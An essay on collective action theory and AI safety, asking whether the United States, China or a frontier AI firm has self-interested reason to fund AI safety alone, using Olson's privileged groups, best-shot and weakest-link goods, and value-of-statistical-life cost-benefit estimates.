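# Do Shared Extinction Stakes Give the United States, China or a Frontier AI Firm Reason to Supply AI Safety Alone?

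## Olson's privileged group and the argument from shared extinction

Collective action theory studies why people, firms and states that share an interest so often fail to act on it. Much of it goes back to *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965), in which the American economist Mancur Olson argued that the rational members of a large group will not voluntarily pay for something that would benefit them all, even when they all agree that it would. He made an exception for small groups. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by supplying the shared benefit even if that member bore the whole cost.

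Many researchers and the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned that advanced systems could end human civilisation or human life. If AI killed everyone, the United States, China and every leading company would lose everything. Each would therefore seem to be the kind of member Olson described, with reason to supply safety alone and no reason to wait for the others. This inference is partly sound, but how far it holds depends on what one actor can achieve alone and what it gives up by acting.

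### Public goods and free riders

Economists call a good public when its supplier cannot feasibly exclude anyone and one person's use leaves no less for others. Street lighting and national defence are standard examples. Olson relied only on the first property: if one member of a group has the good, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that the economic definition has little to do with whether government or private enterprise provides the good, so either a company or a state can supply a public good.

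*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers how well the concept fits AI, and at first it seems to fit well. If one laboratory works out how to keep a very capable system under control and publishes the method, everyone who would have died in an accident is safer, including those who contributed nothing. The same is true if a government refrains from building a system that it cannot control. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes both forms of contribution. People can give up resources to produce a good, or they can hold back from conduct that would do harm if many engaged in it. AI safety requires both, and they involve very different sacrifices.

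Each member of a group that would benefit from a public good can reason that if the others supply it, he will have it without contributing, and if they do not, his contribution alone will not produce it. Either way, he does better not to contribute. When enough members reason like this, the good is not produced, or a few contributors produce too little of it while the rest benefit for free. David Hume described this pattern in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each sees that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand people cannot, since each will try to lay the burden on the others. Olson's favourite example was the state. Although it can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and provides the order on which all business depends, no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions.

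Writers on AI policy often start from the same expectation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for instance, holds that rational and purely self-interested AI firms face "a classic free-rider problem". A privileged group is the exception. The second step of the free rider's reasoning fails there because at least one member would be better off supplying some of the good alone.

### Olson's three kinds of group

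Olson stated the exception as an inequality. Let V<sub>i</sub> stand for what the good is worth to one member, V<sub>g</sub> for what it is worth to the whole group, and C for its total cost. The member has reason to supply the good alone when

V<sub>i</sub> > C.

Dividing both sides by V<sub>g</sub>, and writing F<sub>i</sub> for the member's share of the group's gain (V<sub>i</sub>/V<sub>g</sub>), gives the same condition in another form:

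F<sub>i</sub> > C/V<sub>g</sub>.

Suppose three landowners in a village on a river own a half, three tenths and a fifth of the land, and each benefits from an embankment in proportion to his share. Each metre of height costs 40. The first metre does the most good because it stops the yearly floods, and the third does the least, on average, because the flood it stops is very rare.

| Metre of embankment | Flood it holds back | Cost | Gain to the village | Gain to the largest owner |
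|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The yearly flood | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Second | The flood of a bad decade | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Third | The flood that would sweep the village away | 40 | 30 | 15 |

The largest owner gains 50 from the first metre and pays 40, so he builds it even if his neighbours give nothing, which makes the group privileged. The second form of the test gives the same result, because his 0.5 share of the village's gain exceeds the ratio of the cost to that gain, 0.4.

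Suppose he dies and leaves his land in equal parts to two heirs. The four owners now gain 25, 25, 30 and 20 from the first metre, so none of them will pay the 40 it costs alone. Any two of them could cover the cost together, and each would notice if another refused. Olson called this an intermediate group. Theory alone is not enough to predict whether such a group will obtain the good, but it never does so without some agreement or coordination. If a thousand households held the land in equal lots, each would gain 0.1 from the first metre, and nobody would notice whether any one of them had paid. Olson called this a latent group. It acts only under coercion or when members receive a separate reward for contributing, such as the cheap insurance that comes with union membership.

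Whether a group is privileged depends on how much its most interested member gains, and the number of members is only a rough guide to that. Unequal groups do better than equal ones of the same size, at the expense of their largest members. The big landowner in the village pays for everything while his neighbours collect half the benefit, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, found support for the pattern in data on NATO and the United Nations. Zeckhauser (2015) later explained that, other things equal, a player twice as big benefits twice as much from each unit of the good. The pattern also holds for goods that members supply by restraint. Zeckhauser noted that when the oil exporters' cartel OPEC had to cut production to keep prices up, Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep cuts.

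The oil case is more complicated because, as Olson pointed out, the same firms can share one interest and compete over another. When they lobby for a tariff, one firm's protection does not reduce another's. When they restrict output to raise the price, a firm that refuses to cut back takes sales from the others, and a single such firm can eliminate the benefit of their restraint. AI developers also have both shared and competing interests. One developer's survival does not reduce another's chance of surviving, but a lead is worth having only because rivals lack it.

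### The argument from extinction

In most problems of this kind, those who cause the harm can pass it on to others. The Stanford entry's example is climate change, where today's old and rich leave most of the harm from their emissions to people who are young, poor or not yet born. Similarly, a factory that pollutes a river sends the pollution downstream. An actor who bears so little of the harm may rationally carry on, however large the total.

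An actor that helps to cause human extinction bears the loss itself. A government loses its people, territory and power, and a company loses its owners, staff and customers. No survivors or insurers remain to absorb the loss. The actor has to count its own destruction in full, even if it cares nothing for foreigners or future generations. The research spending, delay and forgone sales that safety requires seem modest by comparison. So V<sub>i</sub> exceeds C, the actor can no longer justify free riding, and it should supply safety even if every rival refuses.

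Olson came close to this argument in a footnote on utopian movements. If the followers of such a movement expect an infinite benefit from success, he wrote, then even a tiny share of it, or a tiny increase in its probability, could outweigh what each of them contributes, and a large group could become something like a privileged one. He was not sure that this was the best way to understand utopians. But the same reasoning applies to preventing extinction, and the leaders of AI companies have publicly accepted that AI poses a risk on that scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the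 continued existence of humanity".

An actor that would lose everything in an extinction would still bear only part of humanity's loss. People who find the argument convincing sometimes say that extinction "internalises" the risk, which wrongly implies that such an actor would weigh the danger as humanity would. If each life counts the same and only people now alive count, a country's share of the group's gain from preventing extinction equals its share of the world's population, which is about 4 per cent for the United States and 17 per cent for China. A company's share is smaller still on any ordinary reckoning.

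Critics of the argument can make the opposite mistake and conclude that nobody will pay for safety alone. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) warns that the personal harm from running such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future, because most of the harm falls on others. That is correct, and it explains why people might knowingly run the risk. But by Olson's second formula, a small share of the gain is enough reason to act alone when the total gain is large compared with the cost. With a share of 4 per cent, the United States has reason to act alone whenever the gain to the world is more than 25 times the cost. If a safety programme costs $100 billion and is worth $10 trillion to the world, the American share of the gain is $400 billion, four times the cost. China, with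 its larger population, would need a gain to the world of only about six times the cost.

### Some safety, enough safety and the best amount

The same 4 per cent share that justifies a first programme also limits how much the United States would spend. Under Olson's rule, a member acting alone buys more of the good until its share of the additional gain to the group equals the additional cost. The United States would therefore stop when another $1 billion brought the world less than $25 billion of benefit. For humanity as a whole, spending is worthwhile until another $1 billion brings only $1 billion of benefit. If Washington considers only its own interest, it will not fund the spending between those two points, even though the benefit to the world would exceed the cost.

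Three claims therefore need to be distinguished, though discussions of AI often conflate them: that somebody will supply some safety, that somebody will supply enough to prevent a catastrophe, and that somebody will supply the amount that is best for everyone. In the village, the largest owner builds one metre, surviving the worst flood takes three, and the best height for the village as a whole is two, since the second metre is worth 60 and costs 40. When the potential loss is human extinction, the last metre may be worth so much that the best amount is also the sufficient amount, but the owner who decides whether to build it still counts only his own share of the gain.

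Olson's argument supports the first claim and neither of the others. Even for that claim he spoke only of a "presumption", since members who could each supply the good may hold back in the belief that another will. He thought that small groups would normally supply much less than the best amount. He allowed that one member of a very large group might provide a little of the good if the group's benefit exceeded the cost a thousandfold or a millionfold, but only a minute fraction of what the group should have. He did not ask whether a given supply would be enough to avert a disaster. A government might pay to test AI models for dangerous capabilities because the tests are well worth the money for its own citizens, without removing most of the danger.

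In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh argued that existing institutions are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk, partly because safety is a global public good and partly because much of the benefit goes to later generations. He may well be right, but underinvestment does not show that no actor has reason to pay alone, because a privileged group also underinvests. Nor does some safety spending show that self-interest will produce an adequate amount.

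### The privileged-group condition

For AI it helps to open up Olson's two quantities, the member's gain and the cost, and see what they contain. An actor has reason to supply safety alone when

Δp × L × w > K + R.

Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the actor's own action causes. L is the actor's own loss if the catastrophe happens, excluding everyone else's. The weight w, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of L that remains after any discounting or neglect by the actor. K is the direct cost of supplying safety, such as research, testing and computing power. R is the prize in the AI race that the actor can expect to forgo by supplying it. The left side is Olson's V<sub>i</sub> and the right side is his C. The group's total gain drops out, as it does in his simpler inequality, so we can apply the test to one state or firm without estimating the value of the human species.

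The argument from extinction rests almost entirely on the size of L. Few who accept the danger would deny that L is enormous, but it is enormous for everyone. If a great loss were sufficient, all of the world's eight billion people would be privileged members with reason to pay for AI safety on their own. A schoolteacher in Peru would lose everything too, but is not a privileged member because nothing a schoolteacher can buy perceptibly changes the probability of extinction. Treating L as infinite would hide this difficulty, since any Δp above zero would then justify any finite cost, for the teacher as much as for the President of the United States. With a finite L, the other terms matter. An actor who gives the loss its full weight and can cut the risk by one percentage point should pay up to a hundredth of L. If the actor gives the loss only a tenth of its weight, the limit falls to a thousandth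 of L.

Δp is also the term that varies most from one kind of safety to another. A single actor can supply some kinds for the whole world, as one space agency could deflect an asteroid. Economists call this a best-shot good. Other kinds are weakest-link goods, which are only as strong as the least careful participant makes them. Beliefs about rivals also matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes developers who think their competitors are less careful than they are, and who therefore see stepping back as increasing the danger. As for R, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium can be in states' own interest once the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy.

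The only candidates for the role of Olson's privileged member are therefore the United States, China and a handful of frontier firms, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their conduct might change the odds for everyone, but how much any one of them can change the odds is disputed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats the danger as grave and concludes that halting the race requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. If that is right, each candidate's L is as large as the argument from extinction claims, but the Δp it could achieve by halting alone is close to zero.

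## Which parts of AI safety one actor can supply alone

Halting is only one way to make AI safer, and a single actor's effort may contribute more to others. How much it contributes depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that efforts add up, so if one member of a group supplies three units of a public good and another supplies four, everyone has seven. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that many public goods do not work this way, and compared the additive rule with two others. In the table, x<sub>i</sub> is the effort of member i and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets.

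| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub> | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Best shot | X = max(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Weakest link | X = min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) | Eradicating polio |

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on its builders' combined work, their total effort matters. If the enemy can climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the height of that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest wall matters.

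Suppose three AI developers put 2, 5 and 8 units of effort into safety. The sum is 15, the best shot is 8 and the weakest link is 2. If the most careful developer goes from 8 to 10, the sum rises to 17 and the best shot to 10, but the weakest link is still 2. Under the weakest-link rule, this developer's Δp is therefore zero, however much effort it adds. Only the developer at 2 can raise the level of safety, and it may have the least reason to. In Varian's model, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies everything under the sum and best-shot rules, while the member with the lowest ratio sets the level under the weakest-link rule. Olson's privileged member can therefore exist under the first two rules, but under the third a member can't improve safety by doing more than the others, however large its stake.

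Hirshleifer's main result seems to point the other way. He found that voluntary supply falls furthest short of the best amount under the best-shot rule, less under the sum rule, and least under the weakest-link rule. In a group of ten identical members, all ten must contribute to raise a weakest-link good by one unit, so the group contributes ten times what one member does and gains ten times what one member gains. The amount that is best for each member is therefore also best for the group. With a best-shot good, one member supplies the extra unit and ignores the nine tenths of the benefit that go to the others. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players contribute in sequence and found the predicted pattern, with the most free riding on best-shot goods and the least on weakest-link goods.

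This result concerns the best amount to supply, not whether one member can supply anything alone. It also depends on all members matching each other's high effort. Under the weakest-link rule, low effort by everyone can be as stable as high effort by everyone, because no member gains by raising its effort alone. Rivals who distrust each other may continue to make no effort.

The economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He called best-shot goods "single best effort" goods. Anomaly's *Book Review* of Barrett (2009) gives asteroid defence and satellite navigation as examples. Barrett also distinguished "mutual restraint" goods, which countries supply by refraining from something, such as nuclear testing. He thought agreements on mutual restraint were hard to enforce, but that agreements on single best efforts normally were not. If one violator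 is enough to cause the harm, mutual restraint follows the weakest-link formula.

### Two ways of classifying AI safety

Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for AI Impacts, applied Barrett's scheme to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. In his account, the technical problem is to give an AI system acceptable values and keep it under control. He argued that this problem, in isolation, is a single best effort, and that some government would probably make a substantial attempt at it. The political problem is to stop any country from capturing the benefits for itself, and to avoid the race that fear of such capture would start. This requires mutual restraint. In a race, governments may put speed before safety, so failure to solve the political problem could also prevent the technical attempt he otherwise expected.

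*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also classes technical breakthroughs, such as new methods for proving that a system meets its specification, as "single best-shot" goods, but it divides the rest differently. It treats developing safety standards as an aggregate effort, Barrett's term for the sum rule, because developers can move to countries with laxer rules. It treats basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.

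The two works therefore differ on the main difficulty. Wulfsohn sees it as the ambition of the few powers able to build superintelligence, and an understanding among those powers might be enough. The 2025 paper is also concerned with every jurisdiction where somebody develops or deploys AI, which makes a single government's task much larger. But it applies Olson's idea directly to the great powers and allows that one of them might supply some safety alone, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. It adds that such uncoordinated decisions could intensify the race and cancel part of the gain.

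Neither scheme separates all the actions a government or frontier firm might take, so the next table lists six of them separately.

| Component | How efforts combine | What one actor can do alone | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | Best shot | Find a method and publish it | Rivals do not use it |
| Tests and standards | Best shot to develop, weakest link to apply | Write them and apply them at home | Developers elsewhere ignore them |
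| Protection of model weights | Weakest link among holders of similar models | Guard its own models | A rival loses or releases an equal model |
| Restraint in its own development | Between sum and weakest link | Remove its own share of the risk | Rivals take its place |
| Control of the chip supply | Best shot while one state holds a bottleneck | Deny chips to others | Smuggling and substitutes |
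| Threats to disable a rival's project | Best shot | Stop or delay the project | Hardened targets, disbelief or retaliation |

### Research, tests and standards

Alignment research seeks ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Once somebody has published a method, nobody else needs to discover it, so the discovery is a best-shot good. But the method protects the world only to the extent that developers use it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a new method removes nine tenths of the risk from any system that uses it. If every developer adopts the method, the risk falls by 9 percentage points. If only the inventor adopts it, and the inventor's systems account for a quarter of the risk, the risk falls by 2.25 points.

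Each rival decides whether to adopt a safety method by applying its own version of the privileged-group condition, with any loss of speed counted in R. Adoption is easy when the method requires little sacrifice and reveals no secrets. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state might share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval.

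A safety method is harder to spread if it slows its users down. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese AI policy has cycled between favoring control and favoring growth as China's view of its technological and economic position has changed. Beijing might therefore accept such a method when it feels secure but not when it believes it is falling behind.

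Some methods have the opposite problem because they also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival would gladly adopt such a method, so the inventor's government may prefer to keep it secret. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls the general difficulty the "safety-capability paradox". It says that shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response procedures are fairly easy to separate from capability, but that much research on alignment and reliability is not. The best-shot argument is therefore strongest for methods that place little burden on the user and do not improve performance much, and these may not include some of the most important methods.

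Tests and standards have the same two stages. One country can write a good test that everyone can use. The UK's AI Safety Institute built a testing platform called Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation built another, called Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues report that an international network of safety institutes then used both in a pilot exercise. But a test doesn't make a model safer if the developer never runs the test or ignores the result.

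Rivals may find standards easier to share than research. A standard usually codifies what all parties already know, so agreeing on one need not reveal secrets or advance anybody's models. Bucknall and colleagues think the same is true of much research on verification, the technical ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre. They are more cautious about tests of AI systems, since a test for help with nuclear or biological weapons can expose sensitive knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful and includes risk evaluations among the areas where cooperation would benefit all sides, along with risk-management standards and certain verification mechanisms.

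### Guarding models and holding back

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Each firm can guard only its own weights. If several firms hold models that could help terrorists make a pathogen, the world is only as safe as the worst-guarded model. Barrett classed securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem for much the same reason. A leading firm is in a stronger position while it alone has such a model, because only its security matters then. Its Δp falls once a competitor with weaker security catches up or publishes an equally capable model.

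Even a leader in AI can protect its model weights from only some thieves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider it feasible to secure weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but implausible to secure them against a superpower. They argue that stopping a superpower would take years of extreme effort and drive away foreign researchers American firms depend on. If they are right, a firm's security can considerably lower the risk of terrorism but can do little to stop a determined rival government from obtaining a dangerous model.

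One developer's restraint can change the risk even if nobody follows, although restraint looks like a pure weakest-link good. If three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 27.1 per cent. If one stops and the others continue as before, the total falls to 19 per cent, so Δp is 8.1 percentage points. But customers, investors and researchers may move to the remaining two, who may also become less careful as their businesses grow. If each of them now has a 14 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is 26 per cent and nearly all of the benefit is gone. At 15 per cent each, the total is 27.8 per cent, slightly higher than if nobody had stopped.

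Restraint by the most reckless developer reduces risk the most, as under the weakest-link rule, but restraint by the others also reduces it. In a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) allowed for such intermediate goods by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smallest the most weight. Whether a real pause is closer to the first version of the example or the last depends on how quickly rivals can replace the developer that stops. Hendrycks and colleagues expect little from a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it.

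### Acting on rivals

Governments can also act directly on other developers by restricting the supply of AI chips or threatening to disable a project they consider dangerous. Either could give a single state a large Δp without its rivals' cooperation.

Chips are a promising target for control because advanced AI requires them in large numbers and few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and the models' benchmark scores. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and locate. A state that controls a necessary stage of production can therefore restrain developers worldwide, whether or not they agree. Such control is a best-shot good only while no other supplier can fill the gap. Once several independent suppliers sell good chips, the least strict one determines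 how many a buyer can get, and the control becomes a weakest-link good.

Smuggling weakens the control even before that happens. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a Singaporean company could buy chips under a valid licence and illegally reroute them to China. They propose that sellers apply for licences naming each recipient, that more officers visit data centres to check that the chips are still there, and that chips disable themselves if they leave their permitted country. They expect these measures to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain, but do not claim that any is perfectly secure. A government could also get around the control by stealing a finished model's weights. It would then not need the chips that trained the model, though it would still need some to run it.

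Preventing a country from making its own chips may be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues urge the United States to manufacture advanced chips at home because it depends on Taiwan for them. A country that the United States has cut off has at least as strong a reason to build its own chip industry, and each successful restriction strengthens that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that AI development may one day need less computing power, which would make any given restriction less effective.

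Chip controls also make the other components harder to supply. Washington designed its restrictions to preserve an American advantage in AI, and Bucknall and colleagues note that they have affected cooperation between the two countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* warns that American limits on technology transfer, which the Biden administration extended in January 2025, could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". A Chinese developer may be less willing to adopt American safety methods while the US government is trying to hold it back. The most defensible claim for chip controls, which Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise, is that they can keep large amounts of computing power from terrorists and small hostile states. Controls may also delay China, but how much this reduces risk depends on what the United States does with the extra time. If it uses a longer lead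 to build dangerous systems faster, Δp could be negative.

Threats of sabotage come closest to Barrett's single best effort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to dominate the world with AI, or risks losing control of it, must expect its rivals to disable the project, and any one rival can do so. The rival's agents might tamper with training data or quietly degrade a training run. It could then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling and power supply, and as a last resort it could use missiles. An attacker needs to succeed at only one weak point. Burying a data centre would offer some protection, but construction could take three to five times as long and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars.

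The threat works only if the state that makes it can detect the project and reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. Visibility and the capacity for sabotage may both decline. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better monitoring and more secure projects could make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The rival must also believe that it will be left alone if it complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes this condition from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that successful deterrence requires both a credible threat and credible restraint. This condition is hard to meet for a state that keeps building powerful AI of its own, since the rival may expect to lose whether or not it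 complies.

Any estimate of Δp must also subtract the risk of war. A single rival can carry out an attack, so a single rival's mistake can start a conflict, and the most suspicious government will determine how often that danger arises. Hendrycks and colleagues propose agreed escalation ladders and inspections to reduce the danger, but no state can arrange those alone. They also expect the resulting stalemate to postpone superintelligence for a time and do not intend it to last for decades. Sabotage also removes only the risk from the rival's project. If the United States disabled a Chinese project and then pursued an equally risky one, the world would still face the risk from the American project.

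## What avoiding catastrophe is worth to one state

A government that can reduce the risk of catastrophe on its own still needs to know how much the reduction is worth to it, which depends on L, the state's own loss if the catastrophe happens. L could include the state's culture, institutions and all future generations, but people disagree widely about how to value those. A simpler question is how much a state should pay if it counts only the lives of its present citizens. This gives a low figure for L, but one that officials can compare with a budget, since many government agencies already put a money value on reducing the risk of death.

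### The value of a statistical life

A crash barrier slightly reduces the risk of death for many drivers, but the transport department deciding whether to build it can't know whose life it will save. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $7 million the value of a statistical life. It measures how much money people would give up to reduce small risks, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

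Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. Researchers can survey a representative sample about what they would pay, or they can infer the rate from what people do. For example, some people buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and workers who service nuclear reactors or test new planes earn more than they would in safer jobs. American agencies rely mainly on such wage differences, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

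In its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013), the US Department of Transportation reviewed recent studies and valued a statistical life at $9.1 million. It has since adjusted the figure every year for prices and real incomes, and now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

### The American calculation

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year programme for the US government and assume it would cut the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the decade's total risk at about 1.85 per cent, so the programme would remove roughly an eighteenth of it.

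The world's population will stay below 9 billion over the period, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, they are worth $1.27 trillion.

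Government analysts give less weight to benefits that come later. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in the official guidance they cite. This leaves $646 billion. The programme costs less than $400 billion, which they assume the government pays at the start. They also calculate that about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who were already alive in 2025, so the programme is worth its cost even if the government counts only the benefit to them.

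In the privileged-group condition, Δp is 0.001, L is about $1.3 quadrillion, w is about 0.5 because of the discounting, and K is $400 billion. If the catastrophe killed everyone, L would be $2.3 quadrillion, or about 80 years of American national income.

Most of the inputs are conservative. The benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost, with the department's main value for 2021 of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate. Changing only the value of a statistical life, to the current $14.2 million, gives a benefit of about $1.3 trillion. Other methods give lower figures. Health economists often value years of healthy life instead of lives, and at $100,000 a year the programme is worth $412 billion, only just above its cost.

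The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what we know about our own. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it is a judgement, and they have no measurements to support it. If the programme cut the risk by only 0.05 points, its benefit would be $323 billion and it would fail the test.

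AI also accounts for only about 3 per cent of the programme's itemised costs, so the programme's overall return can't be taken as the return on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley itemise $319.6 billion before rounding up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of the itemised total is for defence against pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that would search wastewater for new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war cost at most $10 billion, and AI safety and governance might cost up to another $10 billion.

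Shulman and Thornley do not divide the 0.1-point reduction among the three dangers. If the AI measures produced a fifth of it, they would be worth about $129 billion to the United States, 13 times their cost. Even a sixty-fifth would justify their cost. The case for this modest AI spending is therefore much stronger than the case for the whole programme, provided the money has some effect.

The AI measures consist of government-funded research on making powerful systems do what their developers intend, on how neural networks behave, and on norms and institutions for AI. None of this requires an American company to slow down, so R is close to zero. The calculation therefore shows that the United States has reason to fund this research even if no other country does, but not that it has reason to give up a lead in AI.

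### The same programme in China and Britain

The United States has a large population and high incomes, and both raise L. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its officials value a statistical life at about £2 million, or $2.6 million, which is 22 per cent of the main official American figure of $11.8 million. On these figures, the same programme would be worth roughly a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation uses $7 million for the American value. The British value is 37 per cent of that, which would make the programme worth about a thirteenth as much to Britain.

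China has no directly comparable official figure. A common method is to scale down a rich country's value in proportion to income per head. Chinese income per head is a little under a sixth of the American level at market exchange rates, so $7 million becomes about $1.1 million. The table uses the same risk reduction, discount rate and cost for all three countries.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
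|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 330 million | 1.4 billion | 69 million |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $1.1 million (assumed) | $2.6 million |
| Expected lives saved among its citizens | 181,500 | 770,000 | 38,000 |
| Value before discounting | $1.27 trillion | $850 billion | $99 billion |
| Value after discounting at 7% | $646 billion | $430 billion | $50 billion |
| Value per life needed to justify $400 billion | $4.3 million | $1.0 million | $20.7 million |

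Britain's benefit is one-eighth of the cost, whichever American figure is used. China's benefit barely exceeds the cost, and would fall below it if the true Chinese value of a statistical life were 10 per cent lower than assumed. However, scientists and builders cost less in China, so Beijing might be able to run a similar programme for less than $400 billion.

China would save more than four times as many of its own citizens as the United States would, yet the money value of saving them is lower. Poorer people can pay less for safety because they would have to give up more important things. The population shares in Olson's formula, which gave China a much larger stake than the United States, are therefore a poor guide to how much each government would spend. The lower value does not make Chinese lives less important, and China's L will grow with its incomes.

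A country can have reason to pay for part of a programme even if the whole programme fails its cost-benefit test. If the AI measures again cost $10 billion and produced a fifth of the programme's risk reduction, they would be worth about $86 billion to China and $10 billion to Britain, so Britain would roughly break even. By contrast, Shulman and Thornley give an example of a $1 trillion programme that only a coalition could justify on their cautious assumptions.

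### How much of national income to spend

A cost-benefit test can show that a given programme is worth buying, but not how large the best programme would be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, addresses that question with a model of one typical person who stands for society. The person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of life, worth V, which β discounts to the present. The person chooses x to maximise

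u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what that dollar buys if it goes to safety, namely a slightly better chance of living out one's life. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on safety, and if it is smaller, less. Jones then writes s for the share of income that goes to safety and rearranges the condition:

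s / (1 − s) = η × δ × [βV / (u′(c)c)].

The first factor, η, measures how well spending works. Jones suggests that if everyone spent 1 per cent more on safety, the probability of extinction would fall by at least 0.01 per cent of its level, which makes η equal to 0.01. The second factor is the risk itself, which he takes to be 1 per cent. The third is the value of remaining life in years of present consumption, which is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and a year's consumption $56,000. Multiplying the three factors gives 1.8 per cent. The United States would therefore spend about $500 billion a year on reducing the risk from AI, whereas Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over a decade.

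The rough calculation treats η as fixed, although safety spending becomes less effective as it grows. In the full model, Jones starts from a 1 per cent risk of extinction and assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year of national income would eliminate half of that removable risk. On these assumptions, the best course is to spend 15.8 per cent of income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, or to 5.9 per cent if spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk.

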